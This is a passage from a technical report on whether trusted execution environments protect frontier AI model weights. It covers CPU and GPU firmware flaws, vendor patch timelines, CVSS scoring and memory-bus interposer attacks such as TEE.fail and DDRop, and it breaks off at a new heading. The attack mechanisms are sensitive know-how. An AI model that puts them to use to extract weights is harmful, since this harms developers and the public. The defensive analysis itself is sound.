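Two flaws from September 2025 involve debug access, which attackers have used to defeat both SEV-SNP and TDX. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a VBIOS misconfiguration that lets an attacker set an unsafe debug level. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) describes the same problem in the LS10, a switch chip that connects the GPUs. NVIDIA lists denial of service as the only consequence of either flaw, and the VBIOS flaw is scored as causing no loss of confidentiality. That may be right, since a debug level does not necessarily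 give access to memory, but outsiders cannot check without documentation of what each level allows.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* gives the affected versions in a machine-written title, so they are worth confirming with NVIDIA. The most recent of these flaws is in a microcontroller in B300 systems, according to VPNCentral's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026).

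| Flaw | Component | Stated effect | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | Hopper board's management controller | Takeover of the controller | 8.1, high | Updated HGX software |
| CVE-2024-0141 | GPU VBIOS | Denial of service | 6.8, medium | Updated HGX software |
| CVE-2025-23301 | GPU VBIOS | Denial of service | 4.2, medium | Later than 1.7.1 (Hopper) or 1.2.0 (Blackwell) |
| CVE-2025-23302 | LS10 switch chip | Denial of service | No NIST score | Presumably the same release |
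| CVE-2025-33242 | B300 microcontroller | Denial of service, data tampering | – | B300 version 1.4 |

NVIDIA's worst recent firmware flaws are in the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council reported a critical flaw that gives privileged users access to protected areas of the chip. BeyondMachines counts fourteen flaws fixed in the same release, including several in firmware called SROOT. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another, with a severity score of 8.2, that could let a privileged attacker run code and read data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists versions before 1.110.13 as affected. It is unclear whether data-centre GPUs share any of this code, but the flaws show that NVIDIA's low-level firmware can contain the kind of error that would matter in a confidential GPU.

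Driver flaws are separate from firmware flaws. In May 2026, the UAE Cyber Security Council reported a memory error with a score of 8.8 in NVIDIA's Linux driver. A malicious program already in the CVM might exploit such a flaw to get the GPU's master secret. A hostile host would first need a way to reach the flaw from outside the CVM.

### Rowhammer attacks on workstation GPUs

Some of the most dramatic GPU attacks of 2026 have little to do with confidential computing. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a University of Toronto attack on four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With error correction off, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The same team's first attack, GPUHammer, caused 16 per gigabyte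 in 2025.

In 2025, NVIDIA advised turning error correction on. The correction on these cards repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but it can wrongly "repair" three and leave corrupted data without warning. Researchers attacked one section of an RTX A6000's memory for a day with correction on, causing 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair and one that it missed. They then reused code from an earlier attack, GPUBreach, to gain full control of the host computer.

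These results do not show a break of confidential computing on an H100 or a Blackwell data-centre GPU. The H100 uses a different type of memory, stacked inside the chip package. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's GPU, which the host should be unable to do when the GPU belongs to a CVM. Finally, GPUBreach and GPUThor give the attacker control of the host, which confidential computing already assumes the attacker has.

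Rowhammer could still become relevant if someone showed that it works on data-centre memory and found a way to run code on a protected GPU. GPUThor shows that NVIDIA's recommended defence failed about thirteen months after the company published it.

### How much a thin record is worth

A lack of published flaws is more reassuring when researchers have searched thoroughly. As an invented example, suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a GPU's firmware has a flaw that exposes weights. If researchers would have published such a flaw with probability *d*, the lack of a published flaw lowers that chance to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). The chance falls to about 17% if *d* is 80%, but only to about 47% if *d* is 10%.

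Some evidence suggests that Intel's and NVIDIA's designs are stronger than AMD's. MCHECK inspects the host's memory settings before TDX starts, which should block some of the attacks that worked on AMD's PSP. Gu and colleagues looked for unencrypted data on five paths in the H100 and found mostly command headers and signals. That result counts in the design's favor because capable researchers did the search.

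Low scrutiny is still a better explanation for much of NVIDIA's record, since the Google and Microsoft reviews covered only CPUs. NVIDIA credits one outside researcher, Alex Matrosov, with finding four of its 2026 flaws, including the DGX Spark flaw with the score of 8.2. The DGX Spark is a desktop machine, which is far easier for a researcher to buy and take apart than an eight-GPU server, and that may have helped him find the flaw.

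Some flaws also stay out of the public record. Intel generally does not publish a flaw until a fix is available, and thieves who find one do not report it. Public counts can also omit serious flaws that have been disclosed. According to SecurityWeek, the flaws found in Google's 2023 review of TDX received no CVE identifiers, although Intel gave one of them a severity score of 9.3.

An independent review of NVIDIA's firmware and MCHECK, with source access and a published account of the effort involved, would be the best way to tell a strong design from a neglected one. The three TDX reviews provide a rough benchmark. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* states that Google's second review lasted five months. If so, each review found between 1 and 1.5 vulnerabilities a month. There is no clear sign that TDX is running out of flaws, although the teams differed in size and Intel added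 a lot of code between reviews. If a similar team spent several months on the GSP and SEC2 and found almost nothing, that would be strong evidence of better design.

Comparing the results of independent searches would also help estimate how many flaws remain, because the more often two teams find the same flaws, the fewer are probably left. Intel had already fixed more than half of the plausible speculative-execution flaws that Google's reviewers found with Gemini, which suggests that Intel's own staff catch a fair share of that type. Nobody can make this comparison for NVIDIA until at least two teams have examined the same firmware.

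Secret flaws are the hardest to rule out. Researchers could look for them by comparing successive firmware releases to find security fixes that no bulletin mentions, but encrypted firmware would prevent this. Investigations of real intrusions would provide more direct evidence, although an attack that reads memory from the host may leave little trace.

Premise 3 is currently well supported for Intel's TDX module but unproven for MCHECK. NVIDIA's firmware has flaws, and although nobody has publicly shown that any of them exposes weights in confidential mode, that does not prove the GPU is safe.

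## How vendors patch, and what they decline to fix

Premise 4 is that vendors' patches do not close flaws in time. Several companies have to act before a model owner's key service can refuse the vulnerable firmware, and the chipmaker may decide it does not need to fix the flaw.

### From a private report to the key service

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked, the attack that makes the PSP's writes disappear, to AMD in August 2025. AMD gave server makers a corrected firmware package for Zen 5 chips on 26 November, and released packages for Zen 3 on 2 December and Zen 4 on 15 December. Customers learned of the flaw from AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April. It describes a problem with "some Zen 5-based products", although AMD had prepared fixes for all three generations.

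Each server maker has to build AMD's packages into a BIOS update for its own motherboards, which the cloud operator then has to install. This can take a long time even at a large company. When RMPocalypse became public in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Microsoft was still working on a fix for Azure's AMD-based confidential clusters, and that affected Supermicro motherboards needed a BIOS update.

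Finally, the model owner has to raise the minimum firmware version that the key service accepts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to check with their cloud provider that it has deployed the new firmware. That is sensible for a customer who trusts the provider, but an owner who doesn't needs the attestation report, because a dishonest provider could falsely claim to have patched.

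### How a key service recognises old firmware

An SEV-SNP attestation report contains separate version numbers for different parts of the TCB, including the boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. AMD's bulletins usually list the lowest safe values. For Fabricked, AMD tells customers to require SEV-SNP firmware version of at least 0x1D on Zen 3, 0x1C on Zen 4 and 0x5 on Zen 5. For Zen 3, it also lists a "mitigation bit" to check.

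A host cannot easily fake these version numbers, because the PSP derives its signing key partly from them. This helps even against Fabricked, which falsifies the measurement in a report, because the PSP still fills in its own version and signs with the matching key. A key service that requires the fixed version should therefore reject an unpatched host, even if the host has forged the rest of the report.

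This check can fail in several ways. The simplest is that the owner doesn't know which number to demand. AMD published its bulletin on StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, on 15 January 2026 but didn't add the attestation values until 27 February. For those 43 days, customers knew about the flaw but could not look up the safe version in the bulletin.

The version numbers are also awkward to use. For StackWarp, the safe microcode version is 56 on the main Zen 4 server chips (Genoa), 51 on the large-cache version (Genoa-X) and 1B on the version with more cores (Bergamo). If an owner set one minimum for all Zen 4 chips, a minimum of 56 would reject patched Bergamo machines, and a minimum of 1B would accept unpatched Genoa ones. AMD gives no value for a fourth Zen 4 variant, Siena. Retailers can add to the confusion. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a table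 from the server seller Thomas-Krenn, lists the Zen 3 value for Fabricked under SEV and marks the SEV-SNP column as not applicable.

AMD sometimes fixes a flaw without changing the version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the PSP. The Zen 3 package with the fix kept the boot loader's old version number, so an owner who checks only that number cannot tell whether the machine has the fix. AMD lists a separate bit in the attestation report's platform information that customers can check.

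Even a correct policy fails if the thief has already extracted the chip's root seed, since the seed can produce the signing key for any version. The policy also can't take back a data key that the service has already released. And if the provider is slow to patch, the owner must either accept the flaw or take the model offline on the unpatched machines.

### Five flaws and their dates

The dates below for Fabricked, Staleus and StackWarp come from AMD's bulletins and the researchers' accounts, and those for Skyfall and Mior come from The Hacker News. Schlüter and Shinde reported Staleus in September 2025, and AMD's bulletin on it is titled *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*.

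| Flaw | Reported to AMD | Fix released | Public | Days from fix to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 120 to 139 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 176 to 195 |
| StackWarp | – | Microcode on 14 July 2025; server-maker firmware from 30 June to 15 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 185 for the microcode; 31 to 199 for the firmware |
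| Skyfall | – | Microcode on 12 August 2026; server-maker firmware planned for November | November 2026 | About 90 for the microcode |
| Mior | – | SEV firmware on 12 August 2026; server-maker firmware planned for December | November 2026 | About 90 for the SEV firmware |

After receiving the reports, AMD took three to four months to release the Zen 5 fix for Fabricked and two to three months for Staleus. During that time, anyone using SEV-SNP on an affected chip was exposed to any attacker who had found the flaw independently. Model owners could not protect themselves by demanding a safe version, because none existed yet.

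After AMD released a fix, customers were still exposed if their provider had not installed it, and most of them had no way of knowing this. Server makers and cloud operators had the new firmware, and a skilled attacker who obtained a copy could look for the flaw by comparing it with the old version. Owners of model weights could have protected themselves by always requiring the newest firmware, even without knowing what it fixed, provided their cloud operator had installed it.

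AMD fixed Staleus in the same Zen 4 and Zen 5 packages as Fabricked, so an owner who followed that policy and demanded the Fabricked fix on 14 April 2026 may also have shut out hosts vulnerable to Staleus, eight weeks before anyone announced it. This is not certain, because AMD lists no attestation value for Staleus, and a host might be able to update the SEV-SNP firmware without installing the rest of the package.

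Server makers had the fixes for Fabricked and Staleus at least four months before publication, so the owners at risk afterward were those who still accepted old firmware versions. Mior's schedule is worse because the researchers published the attack, with source code, before the date when AMD planned to give server makers the full firmware package. An operator that waits for that package will be exposed to a public attack for roughly three to seven weeks, plus the time its server maker needs to prepare the BIOS update. Operators that can install the August SEV firmware by itself can presumably end their exposure sooner.

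An owner who had followed AMD's advice on Fabricked in April was still exposed to Mior. Similarly, *SKYFALL* attributes its results partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for Transient Scheduler Attacks, the group of timing flaws that the Skyfall attack builds on. AMD disclosed those flaws in July 2025, sixteen months before Skyfall was announced.

The longest exposure may have come before anyone reported the flaws. Schlüter and Shinde tested Staleus on a Zen 4 chip that AMD launched in November 2022. If the flaw was there from the start, those chips were vulnerable for about three years before AMD released a fix. AMD knew about it for only the last two or three months of that period, so faster patching would have shortened the exposure very little.

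Premise 4 is therefore too strong for flaws that vendors know about and agree to fix. A careful owner can refuse old firmware, often before the attack is public. But the owner can't do this for flaws that nobody has reported, and a state that finds its own flaws could use one for years. The premise is closer to the truth for such an attacker, though mainly because the flaws are discovered late.

### Why the severity scores are low

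AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 out of 10 (low) on the older version of CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of security flaws, and 4.6 (medium) on the newer one. Yet the attack let researchers run code in the kernel of a confidential virtual machine.

This is partly because CVSS lowers the score when the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense on an ordinary server, but confidential computing assumes the administrator is hostile, so a model owner should ignore the reduction.

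However, this accounts for only a small part of StackWarp's low score. AMD also rated the loss of integrity as low and recorded no loss of confidentiality at all. The CVSS 3.1 formula is public, so it is possible to work out what the score would be under other assumptions:

| Attacker needs high privileges? | Loss of integrity | Loss of confidentiality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (AMD's rating) | Low | None | 3.2, low |
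| No | Low | None | 4.3, medium |
| Yes | High | None | 6.0, medium |
| Yes | High | High | 7.9, high |
| No | High | High | 9.0, critical |

Removing the privilege requirement adds 1.1 points. Keeping the requirement but rating the damage by what the researchers did with the flaw adds 4.7. AMD's rating may reflect only the flaw's direct effect, a corrupted stack pointer, and leave out what an attacker can do next, which is what matters to an owner of model weights.

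AMD has rated other SEV-SNP flaws that require administrator rights as more severe. The flaw described in AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* is harder to exploit than StackWarp, but it scored 5.3 on the same scale because AMD rated the possible loss of integrity as high. AMD (2026) gave only 1.8, on the newer scale, to a flaw that lets a host discard some of the data that devices write to a CVM's memory.

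Fabricked scores 5.9 and Staleus 4.0 on the newer scale, and the difference comes from a single entry. AMD scored Staleus lower because it considers the attack to need precise timing, since it depends on a race condition, in which events have to happen in a particular order. Schlüter and Shinde report that the attack succeeded every time and that they didn't have to run the CVM one instruction at a time. AMD recorded no loss of confidentiality for either flaw, although both let the researchers read a CVM's memory.

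AMD fixed all of these flaws, but a cloud operator that installs fixes in order of severity could leave them until last. Model owners would do better to ask whether a hostile host could use a flaw to read a CVM's memory or forge its report, and to raise the minimum version if so.

### Reading encrypted memory from outside the chip

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from their TEEs' security guarantees. Four recent attacks use an interposer on a memory module. The interposer reads only ciphertext, but the encryption on server chips has two weaknesses.

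The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt a value can still tell when it appears again at that address. Intel's SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel changed the method to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory.

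Second, it does not guarantee freshness. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but it cannot check whether this is the latest value it wrote there. An attacker can therefore make the processor use old data.

Chipmakers try to restrict software attackers' access to the ciphertext. In a University of Lübeck dissertation, Wilke notes that SGX and TDX stop these attackers from reading or writing it, while SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding stops them only from writing it. An interposer bypasses these restrictions because it reads the signals travelling to the memory module.

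| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Physical access and control of the host | Corrupts or replays encrypted memory on SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | – | Physical access | Puts SGX's attestation key at risk |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the host's kernel | Extracts Intel's attestation keys, and secret keys from an AMD CVM |
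| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the host | Reads and changes the memory of TDX machines, and forges launch measurements |

The low prices matter because people who run TEEs have often argued that such attacks need an expensive laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

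#### Battering RAM and WireTap

Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes any checks on the memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works on systems with DDR4 memory, an older type that many servers still use. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers suspected that a more advanced interposer could also attack DDR5.

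WireTap exposes a weakness in how outsiders check attestation reports. Every SGX machine has its own signing key, so stealing one does not reveal the others. But Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that a verifier can't tell whether a report was signed with a stolen key. One stolen key can therefore undermine every service that accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine.

#### TEE.fail

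TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, with 16 channels between them, and Chuang and colleagues' equipment could monitor only one channel. They worked out which addresses belonged to that channel and changed the operating system's kernel to store the data they wanted there. They then cleared the processor's caches to force reads from main memory, and controlled the protected program's progress so that they could record at the right moment.

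The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel-signed program that certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. To sign, the program processes its secret key a few bits at a time, looking up the table entry that matches each group of bits. They recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program filled the table. Because the encryption is deterministic, they could recognise each entry when the program read it back, which revealed the matching bits and let them recover the key from a single signature.

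With that key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's service gave it the status "UpToDate", so a key service that required the newest firmware would have accepted its reports.

The attack also defeats attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs without extracting anything from a GPU. The owner normally relies on the CVM to confirm that it is connected to the GPU described in the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues forged the CVM's report and presented it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs, including an interface for a language model, without TEE protection.

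If a key service accepted reports from any genuine Intel CPU, a thief who had copied the encrypted weights could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to request the data key.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only particular CPUs that they know to be in secure places, or require proof of a machine's location. Several blockchain projects have started to do this. These checks would stop a thief who uses a server at home, but not someone with physical access to the machine that runs the model.

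TEE.fail also worked on AMD's Zen 5 chips with ciphertext hiding turned on. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as it ran inside a CVM. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, meaning it was written so that its timing would not reveal the key. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to other researchers' work on side channels, recommends constant-time code and points to ciphertext hiding as a defence, but neither was enough against an interposer.

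#### DDRop

Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced DDRop in September 2026. Unlike TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic, DDRop changes what the memory contains. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the interposer causes an error when the processor sends a write command, so the memory module discards the command. It also cuts the wire that the module uses to report errors. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were current.

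On TDX, the researchers used this against page tables, which record where each virtual machine's memory is. The TDX module first fills each new table with empty entries. The researchers put their own entries in that part of memory beforehand and made the interposer drop the module's writes. Their entries stayed in the new table, so a virtual machine they controlled could reach any physical address.

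From there, they read a victim's memory and switched the victim into debug mode. They copied its contents in readable form and restored the original settings, leaving no visible sign. They also replaced a launch measurement, which would let a malicious CVM pass as an approved one. They showed the first two results only in TDX's default memory mode. Intel's stronger optional mode might prevent them.

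The attacker needs access to the server only long enough to insert the board. The team said it would release the board's design, its firmware and the attack code, so later attackers will not have to repeat most of the work.

### Who is responsible for physical access?

AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for Battering RAM because the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not fixing TEE.fail.

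Intel takes a similar position. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and said that the Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key feature could provide additional protection on some Xeon processors. TDX uses this feature, and DDRop broke TDX in its default mode a year later. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that both companies also called TEE.fail out of scope. NVIDIA has the same exclusion, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

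In their defense, the chipmakers published these limits before the attacks appeared. They also have a technical reason for not removing them, since stronger encryption for terabytes of memory is an unsolved engineering problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing CPUs with a microcode update.

The main objection to excluding physical attacks is that customers lose much of the protection they thought they were getting. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the attacks need physical access but replies that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand exactly that. Chuang and colleagues argue more specifically that chipmakers assume the operator will keep attackers away from the hardware, while many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator.

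Vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable if the model owner mainly fears a hacker who breaks into the provider's systems from abroad, because that hacker can't insert an interposer. But it is a serious gap if the owner fears the provider itself, or a government that can order the provider to open a server. The owner then needs someone other than the provider to guard the data centre, which confidential computing cannot supply.

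AMD does not apply its exclusion rigidly. The PSP flaw in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also requires physical access, and AMD called it out of scope, but it released a fix anyway as an extra layer of defence. AMD probably treated this flaw differently because new firmware could fix it, while fixing TEE.fail would require new hardware. If so, "out of scope" sometimes means that the vendor has no practical fix for chips it has already sold.

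For interposer attacks, premise 4 is true on current hardware, because no patch is coming. But these attacks give little support to the complaint about closed firmware. They exploit a weakness in the memory encryption, which is part of the chip's circuits, and publishing the firmware's source would not change it. DDRop's attack on TDX defeated the TDX module, which is firmware whose source is public. The interposer discarded the correct entries that the module wrote.

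## How much protection frontier developers can count on

Premise 5 is that people who want to steal frontier weights can get the access needed to exploit the flaws. The attacks on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA machines require control of the hypervisor or start-up firmware, or a short time alone with an open server. Whether a thief can get any of these depends on who the thief is and whose building the server is in.

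### Attackers and security levels

The usual scale for ranking attackers who might steal model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Independent layers of defence | Confidential computing |
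|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | – | Not required |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts (OC2) | – | Not required |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Two | Not required |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) | Four | Required "when available" |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Eight | Special-purpose devices, unless the network is completely isolated |

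A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force separate from RAND, describes the top category of attacker as an operation equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public research, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same attacker categories to research ideas, which an employee can leak in a short conversation and which no TEE can contain.

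In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for an SL5 site that runs trained models, and claims that developers could build it today with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitioning, formal methods and data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. Because the claim is about a proposed design, it is weaker evidence than a working site would be.

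### What RAND asks of a TEE

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it too immature for production. At SL4, RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attacks, to generate and never release the key that encrypts the weights, and to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses.

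RAND noted in 2024 that the TEEs in GPUs failed the first condition. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all still exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and cheap interposers have since defeated the TEEs in AMD and Intel CPUs. A developer therefore cannot count today's commercial TEEs as the confidential computing that SL4 calls for, regardless of its view on closed firmware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively requires a key service inside the TEE. A thief with a forged attestation report would then have no outside service to request the key from. But a host that can read the CVM's memory would find the key there, so the key's secrecy depends on memory isolation. The arrangement is also awkward to run because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they are switched off.

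RAND also addresses premise 2, and its guidance on keeping weights from states already includes the complaint about closed firmware. At SL4, it calls for audits of the source code behind all hardware, and it names network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap.

On this point, Thiergart and colleagues ask only that AI chips reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed. Their reason is that anyone who can alter the firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. Rejecting unsigned firmware would not fix flaws in the signed version.

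### Who can get the access

RAND asked its experts how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with 38 methods. These are its estimates for three ways of working through people:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

The figures are for an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-guarded data centre should do better. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never obtains them. The experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones, partly because the public rarely learns of OC4 and OC5 operations.

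Even so, the estimates support premise 5 for capable thieves. A physical attack needs only cheap equipment and one technician who can open the right server. RAND also warns against judging safety by what an attack costs to develop, because states maintain and reuse their tools. A state that has already found a flaw in AMD's PSP would spend little to use it against another target.

Closed security firmware mostly doesn't undermine confidential computing's protection against amateurs and opportunists. They might exploit an unpatched host, but they would first have to take control of it.

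### Four places to run a model

| Setting | Who controls the host | Who can touch the hardware | Attacks that apply | What a TEE adds to access controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer's staff | Developer's staff and contractors | Software attacks by intruders or rogue administrators; interposers with inside help | Keeps readable weights from most administrators |
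| Trusted cloud | Provider's staff | Provider's staff and contractors | The same, through a second company's staff and systems | The same, for people the developer cannot vet |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Customer | All known software and physical attacks | Forces a thief to mount a technical attack |
| Site under a hostile government | Operator, under state orders | The state | All of them, with unlimited time | Probably only delay |

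In its own data centre, a developer has to worry about its own staff and about intruders. Even at SL3, RAND wants nobody to be able to read the weights directly and at most 20 people to be able to copy them. Access controls can enforce much of this, but host administrators can often get around them. A TEE makes that harder, but it does not restrain the engineers who sign the loader or run the key service.

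A TEE also doesn't protect copies of the weights kept outside it, and a thief who can reach an unencrypted copy doesn't need to attack the TEE. Weights are normally unencrypted during training, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a TEE or destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

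A TEE probably adds the most protection when a developer trusts a cloud provider's intentions but not every employee or the provider's ability to keep hackers out. Many people the developer cannot vet control the host, but the provider's guards keep most of them away from the memory sockets. The main danger is an intruder who controls the hypervisor, and some attacks on AMD require only that control.

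RAND doubts that an ordinary cloud service can reach SL4. It wants the developer's hardware kept in at least a separate room, which may require a custom arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe the Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that its own operators have no access to customers' data. Amazon promises this in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the claim. The promise still depends on Amazon being honest about its own hardware, so it is most useful to a developer who already trusts Amazon.

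On a customer's premises, a TEE should be enough to stop a curious employee who administers the host. But the customer owns the server and can open it to install an interposer without anyone outside the company knowing. Refusing old firmware does not help against an interposer.

Ordinary access controls add almost nothing here, because the customer is the administrator. The TEE is the only technical barrier, and the developer otherwise depends on contracts and the customer's reputation. These may restrain a large company quite well but are less likely to restrain one of its technicians who has taken a bribe.

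**A site under a hostile government.** RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that has to work in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The government there can order the operator to hand over a server and keep it for months, and no guard will report the theft. Premise 5 is therefore true by definition at such a site. A developer should not send weights there unless it can accept losing them.

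The TEE therefore matters most on a customer's premises or under a hostile government, where the developer has no other technical barrier. Attackers can also break it most easily there.

### How the number of machines changes the risk

Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 hosts, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year that someone physically breaks its TEE. The chance that all of them survive the year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one break is about 63%. To keep that below 1%, the developer would need to cut the yearly risk for each host to about 1 in 100,000.

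A flaw in shared firmware works differently because it exposes every host at once. Suppose there is also a 5% chance per year that a thief finds such a flaw and can use it on the developer's machines:

| Hosts | At least one physical break | Shared flaw | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% | 14.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5% | 65.1% |

These probabilities are all invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. Using fewer hosts greatly reduces the physical risk but does not change the risk from the shared flaw. Most of the danger therefore comes from physical breaks with 1,000 hosts and from the shared flaw with 10.

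The shared flaw, which exposes 1,000 copies of a model instead of one, is worse because the thief can choose whichever host is easiest to reach, and because the same flaw may expose the models of every developer that uses the chip. For a single model, the number of exposed copies hardly matters in itself, since the copies are identical and a thief needs only one.

In practice, physical breaks would not be fully independent of each other, because publishing an interposer design raises the risk for every host it fits. A large model may span several servers, so that one server's memory holds only part of it. This gives limited protection, because one server may hold the data key for the whole encrypted file. RAND adds that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

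Many of the secrets that confidential computing protects can be replaced after a leak, as when a bank issues new passwords, but a developer can't recall or change stolen model weights, even after patching the flaw that exposed them. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

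### Whether TEEs reduce the risk overall

On a host without a TEE, any administrator can copy the weights with standard tools, and so can a hacker who takes over an administrator's account. To get past a TEE, they have to find a host with a known flaw, discover a new flaw, or open the machine. Most insiders have neither the skill nor the nerve to do this, and RAND's experts considered insiders a major source of risk. A developer that rejects TEEs because a state could break them would give up protection against less capable attackers.

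Stealing weights from a TEE can also leave evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service, so that a thief who obtains the key with a forged report at least leaves a record of the request. An inspector can find an interposer because it is a physical device, and some attacks require the thief to restart a server. But a forged request can look normal, and several of the attacks on AMD and Intel leave no sign that the CVM can detect.

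The case against TEEs is that they encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as running a model in more places. Suppose a developer without TEEs keeps its model on 10 hosts, each with a 1% yearly chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 10%. If TEEs cut the risk per host to 0.1% and the developer therefore expands to 1,000 hosts, that chance rises to 63%, even though each host is safer.

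Misleading claims add to this danger. For example, RAND's AI security guide includes the vendor's "tamper-proof" claim, which conflicts with RAND's 2024 report. That report found that GPU TEEs had no protection against physical attacks. A manager who reads only the guide might approve a deployment that the report's findings would not justify.

Dependence on a few chipmakers is the other serious objection. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between SL5 facilities. If one device has a flaw, the other still protects the data. A server with an AMD CPU and an NVIDIA GPU also uses two suppliers, but neither chip protects the data if the other has a flaw.

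A different design could at least remove the need to trust the CPU's firmware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one in which only the AI accelerator can obtain the data key, and the host only passes along encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that excludes the CPU in this way. Known attacks on AMD's and Intel's CPUs would no longer reach the weights, but the developer would depend entirely on the accelerator's firmware. Current NVIDIA chips do not offer this, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop.

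TEEs seem worth using wherever the developer would have run the model even without them, but they are a poor reason to run it somewhere new.

### Defences that do not depend on the firmware

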